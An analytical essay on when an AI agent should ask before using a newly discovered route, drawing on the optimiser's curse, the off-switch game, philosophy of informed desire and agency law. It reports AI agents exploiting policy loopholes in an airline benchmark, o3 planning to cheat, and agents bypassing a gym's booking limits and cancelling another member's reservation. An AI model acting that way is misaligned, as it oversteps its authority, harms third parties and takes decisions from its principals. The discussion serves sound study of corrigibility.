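The robot has to estimate p. If it estimates 1% and the truth is 5%, it will act, expecting 5.34 points, and get 2.70 on average. Asking would have yielded an average of 4.70, so the robot loses 2 points on average by misjudging p.

An agent that searches many routes is more likely to make this mistake. Suppose the robot finds ten routes as quick as the tunnel, and the user has a 5% chance of objecting to each. Its estimate for each is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 9%, which is right on average. With only one route, it would underestimate the risk a third of the time. With ten routes and independent errors, the probability that at least one looks like a 1% risk is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. The robot will choose that route without asking.

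This is an example of the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated. In their illustration, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. With 30 options, it is about 2 too high on average, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

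The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their original figure of 0.22. It falls to 0.07 when the values are three standard deviations apart.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the estimated benefits of a chosen policy can be large and spurious even when the model used to estimate them is accurate, stable and well calibrated.

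The robot decides whether to ask by comparing one estimate with a fixed limit, here 1.7%, so an error in that estimate can change whether it asks even if it doesn't change which route is best. A comment on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* objects that the curse disappoints people but doesn't make optimising a mistake, since choosing the highest estimate still gives better results on average than not optimising. This is a fair point about choosing between routes, but it doesn't apply to the decision whether to ask.

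The curse can also lead to a worse choice if some estimates are less reliable than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labelled 50. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but their labels are unreliable, and the highest is 60. The robot's estimate for a corridor it uses every day is like the accurate label, and its estimate for a new route is like one of the unreliable ones.

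Smith and Winkler's solution is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how such options usually turn out. If the robot knew that the probability of objection was 5% for all ten routes and that its estimates differed only by chance, it would ignore the estimate of 1% and ask. But to form a reasonable prior, it needs to know how users have reacted to similar routes, and it may have no record of this.

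In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI systems that learn what people value. He argues that a system optimising its estimate of human values will tend to choose options whose value it has overestimated. For example, a robot that doesn't know its user is concerned about the sterile store will overrate routes through it.

### Answers that carry little information

The rule assumes that a user who objects will say no. Suppose they say yes with probability m, because the question was unclear or they didn't read it. Asking then yields

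(1 − p)G − pmL − c

and acting beats asking when p(1 − m)L is less than c. If p is 5% and m is 90%, asking yields 2.00 points and acting yields 2.70.

Taken literally, this gives an agent that asks unclear questions a reason to stop asking. But a clear question would yield up to 4.70 points, so the agent should improve the question before it considers acting without an answer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic says most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To estimate m, one would need to know how many people approved something they would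 have refused on reflection, and the 97% doesn't show that.

### Losses that are hard to bound

The limit of 1.7% depends on L being 60. If contamination in the store could infect a patient, L might be 6,000, and the robot should act only if the chance of objection is below 1 in 6,000. To be 95% confident of this from experience alone, it would need about 18,000 comparable cases with no objections, and it has no such record for a route it has just discovered.

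L is easier to bound when someone can undo the action. If the robot stops at the tunnel entrance and the user calls it back, they lose a minute or two. If a surgeon uses a contaminated instrument, nobody can undo the harm. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses a more extreme example, in which an AI system considers a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. If the system were confident enough that people would approve, it might carry out the plan without asking. People could then tell it that it was wrong, but they couldn't restore the blue sky.

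The rule can miss losses to other people. It counts the tunnel as a gain whenever the user would approve of it, but a user in a hurry might approve a route that endangers patients. Asking this user would not protect the patients, so the robot would have to subtract the expected harm to them from G or ask someone who can speak for them.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a similar choice in which asking carries no penalty. A robot can take an action, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to a human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to maximise value for the human but doesn't know U, which may be negative. The human knows U and, if rational, will allow a proposed action only if U is not negative.

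Acting is worth E[U] on average, and waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, because the human allows good actions and stops bad ones. Its advantage over the better of the other two choices is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}

Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot's alternative is to take corridor A instead of switching off, Δ becomes min{(1 − p)G, pL}. The hospital rule is therefore the off-switch game with a penalty c for asking, and the robot should ask when Δ is greater than c. At a 5% chance of objection, Δ is 3 and c is 1, so asking is 2 points better than acting.

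Neth uses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the game. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because the user has a 60% chance of saying yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the assistant still has a reason to ask, but a much weaker one.

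### When the reason to ask disappears

If the robot is certain of U, the human's answer can't teach it anything about their preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting for the answer is no better in this case than doing what the robot already thinks best, and is worse if the human might make a mistake. But the robot's certainty may be unjustified. Freedman and Gleave describe an agent so convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream that, when they ask for chocolate, it puts the request down to a bias against admitting to plain tastes.

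The reason to ask also disappears if the human is unreliable enough. In the game's example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The slope π′ is steeper when the human's decisions depend more strongly on U. The car is nearly certain that it should drive to the preschool, so σ is small, and the toddler's decisions barely depend on U. Waiting therefore has negative value.

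For a confident agent, even a small error rate can be enough. Suppose the answer about the hotel is wrong with probability ε, whether or not the user wants the booking. With the range from −10 to 90, asking is worth

0.9(1 − ε) · 45 − 0.1ε · 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40, the value of booking without asking, once ε is above about 1.2%. Neth argues that this undermines the purpose of the game, which was to keep people in control even when designers can't specify human preferences correctly. If answers can be wrong, the robot's willingness to wait depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, and these beliefs may be just as hard to specify.

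Disregarding some answers can be reasonable. Milli and colleagues found that a robot can do better by overruling mistaken orders, provided its model of the person is good enough. But *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a system should accept human redirection even if its code contains errors. An agent that asks only when its own calculation favours asking doesn't meet this standard, because that calculation may contain the error.

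Designers could make the robot permanently less certain than its evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this made the robot more willing to wait but reduced the value it produced. The reduction was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, and an agent that searches for new routes would have more.

### When the robot knows more than the user

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, which isn't true of a user who believes the tunnel is sealed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) studies what happens when each side has information the other lacks.

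In one of their examples, an assistant has code that would delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
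| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should say yes only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant gives up the chance to prevent a loss of 1 from running old code on version 2.0, but gains 3 from running old code on version 1.0, where a user who couldn't tell which code it was would have refused.

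Garber and colleagues prove that an AI system can always wait and still achieve the best possible result if the human knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything the human knows. In the hospital, only the robot knows about the tunnel and only the user knows how much they care about the store, so neither condition holds.

If the robot can tell the user everything it knows, letting the user decide is again an optimal policy, which strengthens the case for asking. But Garber and colleagues also found that giving the robot one more possible message can make it wait less often. Their results assume that the user is rational, that there is only one decision, and that asking has no downside.

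A user may refuse only because they still think the tunnel is sealed, in which case the robot can't tell from the refusal how they feel about the store. But they may also have a good reason. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, a human may have crucial information that the robot lacks. For example, the user may know that staff are fumigating the store that morning. So even a robot that knows exactly what its user cares about may still need to ask.

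### What the user would want if informed

Someone might defend a trip through the tunnel by saying that the user would have approved if they had known the facts. Some philosophers define a person's good in a similar way. Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains that on full-information accounts, a person's good is roughly what they would want for themselves if they fully understood their situation and the lives open to them.

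Peter Railton developed one such account in the 1980s. He asks what a person would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to choose clear fluids. Michael Smith gives a related account in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, what a person has reason to do depends on what they would want themselves to do in their actual situation if they were fully rational, which includes having the relevant true beliefs and no false ones.

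Lonnie wants to feel better but is wrong about what would help, much as a user who believes the tunnel is sealed wants a quick delivery but is wrong about the route. Someone could correct either belief without changing what the person cares about.

On these accounts, the informed person also advises the actual one. The robot therefore has to consider what an informed user would want it to do for a user who doesn't yet know about the tunnel. The informed user might want it to use the tunnel but ask first, especially if asking takes only a minute.

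Connie Rosati, whose 1995 article Norlin reviews, argues that a person's good must connect with what they care about. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu says Rosati thinks the judgements of our fully informed selves lack authority over us. Full-information accounts identify a person with their present motives, but people can have ideals that conflict with those motives, and can ask what kind of person to be. Rosati also doubts that one person could fully grasp every life open to them, since understanding some lives from the inside might require a different character.

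Beaulieu replies that personal ideals can count as part of a person's motives. Sarch (2010) disputes the premise that something can be good for a person only if they can care about it, and argues that all five of Rosati's arguments for it fail.

Rosati's objection is a serious problem for an agent that claims to know how someone should live. It matters less for a user who is wrong only about the tunnel. They need to learn that it is open and that it passes through the store, which won't turn them into a different person, and they can then say whether the robot's reasons persuade them. The objection is stronger if the user has never thought about deliveries through a sterile store, because they may form a view only after hearing about it, and the robot can't assume what that view will be. A user who knows the tunnel is open but presumes that no robot would go through the store has no false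 belief about the building to correct, so the robot has no reason to expect that they would approve if they knew more about the building.

### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices, or making choices for them, for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. He thinks that if there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back without really infringing their liberty, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn them and let them decide.

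Mill's example supports acting on someone's behalf when they have a false belief, the danger is certain and there is no time to explain. A hospital robot might be in this position if a dangerous chemical had spilled in corridor A, a patient urgently needed the medicine, and nobody was answering messages. But the ordinary tunnel trip saves only six minutes, and the robot usually has time to ask.

The user may object that the decision was theirs to make, even if they would have chosen the tunnel. One could reply that the robot isn't being paternalistic, because it doesn't stop the user from doing anything, but that doesn't address who should have decided. Under the original rule, this objection carries no weight because every trip the user would have approved counts as a pure gain.

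Let d be what the user loses by not being consulted, whether or not they would have approved. Acting now then yields (1 − p)G − pL − d, which beats asking only when pL + d is less than c. At a 1% chance of objection, pL is 0.6, so the robot should ask if d is more than 0.4. If the user values being consulted as much as the minute it takes to ask, d is 1, and acting never beats asking, however sure the robot is that they would say yes.

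## Who has the authority to allow the new route

A user can like a route without having the authority to allow it. Suppose the hospital user is a ward nurse, and a different department runs the sterile store. When the robot mentions the tunnel, the nurse says yes at once because the medicine will arrive six minutes sooner. The robot has correctly predicted what the nurse wants, but the nurse can't give it permission to drive through another department's store.

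The calculation of when to ask treats the user's "yes" as settling the matter. That works only if the decision belongs to the user.

### The airline ticket

τ²-bench, a test made by the company Sierra, measures how well AI agents handle customer service. The agent talks to simulated customers, uses the company's booking tools and has to follow its written policy. In the airline part of the test, the policy bans changes to basic economy bookings. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the model found two ways to give these customers new flights anyway:

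- **Upgrade first.** The policy lets any customer change cabin, and lets customers outside basic economy change flights. Claude moved the customer to a higher cabin and then changed the flights. It could also move the customer back down afterwards.
- **Cancel and rebook.** Claude cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a modification.

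The model looked for loopholes at several stages of its development, though nobody had told it to. Anthropic interprets this as a response to the customers' distress. When one simulated customer had to rearrange flights after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning.

The upgrade route resembles the hospital route that combines three lifts. All the facts about the airline were available to everyone. Whoever wrote the policy knew about cabin changes and flight changes, but may never have considered combining them.

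The test scored both routes as failures because its grading rules required the agent to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the airline tasks, or 67.9% according to a note elsewhere in the system card. It scored 87.8% on a version that Anthropic had corrected. Anthropic also fixed other faults in the tasks and the grading, so the difference doesn't measure how much the loopholes lowered the score. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how reliably they follow a policy.

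### Two verdicts from one company

Anthropic described the upgrade route differently in two documents from the same month. The public announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls it "insightful (and legitimate)" and attributes the failing score to a form of help that the test's makers hadn't anticipated. The system card calls the result "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent".

Each document also concedes something to the other view. The announcement acknowledges that a clever path around an intended limit could count as reward hacking in other contexts, and the system card praises the model's close reading and its helpfulness. But the two documents give different impressions of whether the airline would object, which depends on what the ban is for.

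As an invented example, suppose a basic economy ticket costs 100, an economy ticket costs 160, and the airline refunds the difference when a customer moves down a cabin.

| What the customer does | Total paid | What the customer ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Buys economy at the start | 160 | An economy ticket, with changes allowed |
| Upgrades, then changes flights | 160 | An economy ticket on the new flights |
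| Upgrades, changes flights, then downgrades | 100 | A basic economy ticket on the new flights |

If the airline only wants people to pay for the right to change flights, it has little reason to complain about the second customer, who has paid. The third customer has paid nothing for that right.

But the airline may want customers to pay for flexibility before they know whether they will need it, in which case the second row is also a problem. Suppose everyone would buy economy in advance to be able to change flights, and one in ten later needs to. Once customers learn that they can upgrade at the last minute, only that one in ten will pay the extra 60, and the airline's average revenue from flexibility will fall from 60 per customer to 6.

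The reasoning Anthropic published with the announcement doesn't address any of this. The model noted that the ban on changing basic economy flights was clear, found the rule on cabin changes, observed that an upgrade would cost the customer more, and concluded that the plan was within the policy. It compared the plan with the policy's wording and didn't discuss the ban's purpose.

Anthropic then added to the policy that the intent was to prevent any path to a modification, and the model stopped using the loopholes. In METR's trial, by contrast, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs after METR told it to use only the methods the designer intended. A gap in the instructions therefore explains the airline result better than a disposition to ignore them. But the result doesn't prove that the model had misunderstood the original policy, because a model might guess the purpose of a ban and still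 treat anything the wording leaves open as allowed. Anthropic gives no figures for this test.

Anthropic recommends that companies write policies precisely enough to close loopholes, especially when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one method. Like a penalty for entering the sterile store, such a policy doesn't have to list every method. "Basic economy customers may not get different flights by any route" covers the upgrade, the cancellation and any other method.

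### Whether the agent works for the airline or the customer

In the test, the agent plays an airline employee. The airline wrote the agent's instructions and gave it access to the bookings, so the airline is the principal and the customer is someone the principal deals with. Pleasing the customer helps the airline up to a point, but the customer can't exempt the agent from the airline's policy.

Now suppose a personal assistant contacts the airline on the customer's behalf. It finds the same rules and proposes an upgrade followed by a change of flight. This is what people hope for from a good travel agent. The airline can protect its interests by refusing the request or rewriting the rules.

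| Route | Agent working for the airline | Agent working for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade, then change flights | Allowed if the airline would accept a late payment for flexibility | Allowed if the customer agrees to the price |
| Upgrade, change flights, then downgrade | Doubtful, because it gives away what the airline sells | Allowed if the airline agrees to each step without being misled |
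| Cancel and rebook | Allowed if the customer gets no refund or fare that the policy withholds | Allowed if the customer accepts the cost |

The verdict in the announcement is easiest to defend from the customer's point of view, while the verdict in the system card is easiest to defend from the airline's. A human clerk who felt sorry for a bereaved customer could reconcile the two by asking a supervisor for an exception, which would let the airline decide how generous to be with its own money.

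An agent can also work for both sides of a transaction. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) then requires it to deal fairly with each principal, tell each one that it also represents the other, and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect their judgement. Such a booking agent would have to tell both the airline and the customer about the loophole.

### Authority in agency law

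The American Law Institute is an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* sets out the general principles that American courts apply when one person acts for another. Under these principles, an agent is someone who has agreed to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

An agent has *actual authority* if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act that way. The belief also has to rest on the principal's *manifestations*, meaning what the principal has said or done. Two examples in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, a free textbook, show why both conditions matter:

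- The owner of a bike shop asks an assistant for a cup of coffee, and the assistant charges a $12,000 espresso machine to the owner's account. The assistant probably has no authority, because this isn't a reasonable reading of the request.
- An assistant reads in a trade magazine that bike shop owners like their assistants to bring them coffee, buys one for $5 and has the bill sent to the owner. The assistant probably lacks authority here too, even if the owner is glad of the coffee, because the belief came from the magazine and not from the owner.

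The second example shows the difference between authority and approval. A hospital robot might have learned from thousands of other hospitals that nurses like quick deliveries. It might be right about this nurse, but its confidence would still be based on other people. The textbook adds, though, that hiring someone as an assistant may itself suggest that they should fetch coffee. Similarly, giving a robot the job of delivering medicine suggests that it is allowed to choose between ordinary corridors.

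A principal can also approve an action afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Ratification can bind the principal to what the agent did, but it doesn't mean the agent had actual authority at the time.

### How an agent should read its instructions

Section 2.02 of the *Restatement*, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), covers how to interpret a principal's instructions. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the instructions, given the context and the agent's duty to the principal.

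A robot that has heard its user complain about porters cutting through the sterile store can't treat the missing penalty in its scoring rule as permission to do the same, because it knows what the user meant. If it has heard no such complaint, it has to make a sensible inference from the context, including the purpose of a sterile store.

An agent's authority also extends to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol for the journey at the principal's expense, but can't sell the principal's house.

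In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska*, Frank Koricic took his elderly mother to a nursing home and signed the admission papers for her in another room. One of them was an agreement to settle any dispute by arbitration instead of in court. It stated that signing was not a condition of admission. The mother later died, and Frank sued the home for negligence. The home argued that his signature kept the case out of court. The appeal court disagreed because the mother had authorised him to sign whatever her admission required, but not an optional agreement that gave up her right to a trial.

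A federal court in Pennsylvania reached the opposite result in a similar case, *Northern Health Facilities v. Batz*. John Batz, who was blind, told a nurse that his wife should sign the papers for him, and he stayed in the room while she read and signed them. The court found that he had expressly authorised her to sign the papers, including the arbitration agreement. The documents in the two cases did much the same thing, but the results differed because of what each patient had told other people.

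The tunnel resembles Frank's optional paper in that the robot can deliver the medicine without it, and using it may give up something the user cares about. But a principal usually leaves the route to the agent as a detail, and the court in *Koricic* accepted that an agent without specific directions may use its discretion over details. A second ordinary corridor would be such a detail, but the store makes the tunnel harder to treat as one.

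Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. For example, if a dangerous chemical spills in corridor A, a robot's standing orders to use that corridor don't authorize it to carry the chemical onto the ward.

### The duty to pass on information

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies these rules to AI systems. Under section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that are material to the agent's duties or that the agent knows, or should know, the principal would want. In the hospital, the open tunnel and the sterile store are both such facts. A robot held to this standard would have to report the tunnel even if it always took corridor A.

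The agent also has to disclose material facts if it wants the principal's consent to release it from its duty of loyalty. Section 8.06 also requires good faith and fair dealing, and the consent has to cover either a specific act or a type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the work. If a robot recommended the route through the store because it scored higher, and hid the better route through the loading bay, the user's "yes" wouldn't meet this standard.

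Kolt also draws on the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement*. DeMott writes that an agent's duty of loyalty forbids it from using gaps in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party, unless the principal consents. The airline's customer is a third party. An agent that uses a gap in the policy out of sympathy gains nothing for itself, but it still benefits the customer at the airline's expense.

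These rules lead to a fairly clear result in the airline case:

1. The airline expressly allowed each step of the upgrade route. This counts in the agent's favour.
2. The airline also expressly banned the result for basic economy customers. A reasonable employee would notice the conflict between the ban and the sequence of steps.
3. If the employee knew that the ban was meant to cover every route, that meaning would count, and the employee would have no authority to use the loophole. Anthropic's more explicit policy supplied exactly this information.
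4. If the employee didn't know, either reading might be reasonable, and the sensible step would be to ask. Kolt notes that agents sometimes have a legal duty to seek clarification, although every question reduces the benefit of having an agent.
5. In either case, the employee would have to tell the airline about the loophole, because any airline would want to know.

The fifth step matters most over time because one report lets the airline decide whether to keep the loophole for all its customers. An agent that quietly uses the upgrade route in hundreds of sympathetic cases makes that decision for the airline.

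The customer might keep the new flights even if the agent had no authority to change them. If the airline's conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that its agent can make the change, the agent has *apparent authority*, and the airline may have to honour the booking. This protects the customer but doesn't excuse the agent. An agent can have the power to bind its principal without the right to use that power, just as the robot's map makes it able to use the tunnel without giving it permission.

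### Where the comparison with human agents is weak

Legal scholars used to treat software as a tool. In 2006 DeMott compared it to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, none of which has beliefs that could be judged reasonable. Kolt argues that such comparisons no longer fit systems that can plan, withhold information and deceive people. Agency law, however, was made for people and organisations. Its duties provide a standard for judging what an AI system does, but applying them doesn't make the system legally responsible.

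The central test is also hard to apply. A court can ask a clerk what they believed and judge whether the answer is credible, but Kolt points out that researchers are still working out what AI systems know and whether they report it accurately. In experiments by Okcu and colleagues, a model could correctly report a wall and still choose to walk into it, so a correct answer may not show what guided an action.

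*Comment f* to section 2.02, which Kolt quotes, says that an agent might depart from its instructions because it reads them from a different perspective than the principal's, which is close to a model mismatch. Between two people in the same trade, such differences are usually small. An AI agent that can search thousands of combinations of rules may find readings that no clerk would have considered, so "what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand" gives it less guidance. One answer is to hold the agent to the reading a reasonable clerk would reach and have it report any others it finds.

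### The rules that developers publish

AI companies also publish rules for whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* places a "Chain of Command" at the centre of the company's rules. The chain determines which instructions apply when OpenAI, the developers who build products with its models, and users give conflicting ones. Developers generally rank above users. In the airline case, the airline would be the developer, so its ban would override the customer's request.

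This ranking settles which instruction prevails when two conflict, but someone still has to work out whether they do. If the ban covers only direct changes, the customer's request for an upgrade doesn't conflict with it. Under the Model Spec, models should therefore also consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. In longer tasks, OpenAI expects a model to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists other ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, such as expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves.

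Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude has a similar ranking. It calls both the business that deploys the model and the person using it principals, and asks Claude to treat the business roughly as an employee would treat a fairly trusted employer. Under it, the airline's customer is a principal with less say than the airline, whereas in agency law the customer would be a third party.

The two companies' rules compare as follows on the choices that a new route raises:

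- **Literal and intended meaning.** Both companies want the model to look beyond the wording. Anthropic's formula is that Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally. The cancel-and-rebook route depends on a very literal reading of "modification".
- **Obstacles.** Anthropic's constitution deals directly with what to do when a permission or a failed test blocks a task. Claude should be wary of convincing itself that a safeguard doesn't apply, and it may simply report that it can't do the task as set. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the advice to stay within bounds.
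- **Side effects.** OpenAI makes controlling them a general requirement. Anthropic asks for special caution about destructive actions.
- **Asking first.** Anthropic accepts that waiting for a person can be costly, and wants Claude to look for ways to keep working in the meantime. It considers a pause most worthwhile just before a destructive step. OpenAI's emphasis on informed decisions also favours telling the user first when a choice is significant.

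Under either set of rules, the best response to the airline's customer would probably have been to explain the ban and pass the upgrade idea to someone at the airline. Anthropic published this version of the constitution after the airline test, so the test doesn't show whether the constitution's advice on obstacles would have changed what Claude did.

### A route the user could not authorise

Rankings of developers and users don't help when the person with a right to object gives the agent no instructions. The security firm Aikido tested such a case in August 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the firm built an imitation of a gym's booking system, with weaknesses that let an agent do things the gym didn't intend. Aikido then had Claude Opus 4.6, running through an agent framework called OpenClaw, book classes for a user.

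The gym allowed bookings only one week ahead. The agent got past this limit in nine of ten runs, five of them after the user's first message. It also cancelled another simulated member's reservation in two runs. The researchers never explicitly told it to exploit a weakness.

The test was based on a real incident. Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer, had asked his assistant to book a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether it could move him higher. Without being told to, the assistant cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list, which moved Bird to third. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gym members*, the assistant was checking whether it could cancel other people's places, and when asked to reverse the cancellation, it reported that it couldn't.

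Bird's question can be read as a request for information, a request to act, or both, but the reading matters less here than in the airline case. Even if Bird had said, "Yes, cancel that person's place," the assistant would have had no right to cancel it, because the place wasn't Bird's. A principal can't give an agent permission that the principal doesn't have. Agents also have a duty to follow only lawful instructions.

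In the gym case, the gym was also wrong about what was possible. It assumed that members could book at most a week ahead and cancel only their own places, but its system allowed more. That mistake created the new route, and explaining the route to the user wouldn't have corrected it. The gym needed to know about the route so that it could repair the system, and the other member needed to know that they had lost their place.

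Booking too early and cancelling someone's place differ in who could allow them. The gym could let a member book two weeks ahead. It could also remove someone from a waiting list under its own rules, but not just because another member's assistant asked.

| Route | Who could allow it | Would the user's approval be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel through a store the user runs | The user | Yes, if they know where the tunnel leads |
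| Tunnel through another department's store | That department | No |
| Airline's agent changes a basic economy flight | The airline | No, if the "user" is the customer |
| Booking a gym class too early | The gym | No |
| Cancelling another member's place | That member, or the gym under its rules | No |

Aikido tested only one version of OpenClaw with one imitation gym, and Claude Opus 4.6 ran without its usual option to reason at length before acting. The researchers expected more reasoning to lead to more refusals. The nine-in-ten result is therefore evidence about this setup, not about AI agents in general. Anthropic had warned before releasing the model that it was sometimes too ready to take risky actions without asking permission.

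Asking first would have helped only if the assistant had asked the right person. It could have told Bird that the only way to move him up was to remove someone else, and Bird might have refused. If he had agreed, the assistant would have needed to ask the gym, which would presumably have said no and fixed its system.

The hospital robot is in a similar position with the nurse. Its message should name the department that runs the sterile store, and the request for permission should go to that department. The nurse can still decide whether to ask for the sake of six minutes. Until the department replies, the robot takes corridor A.
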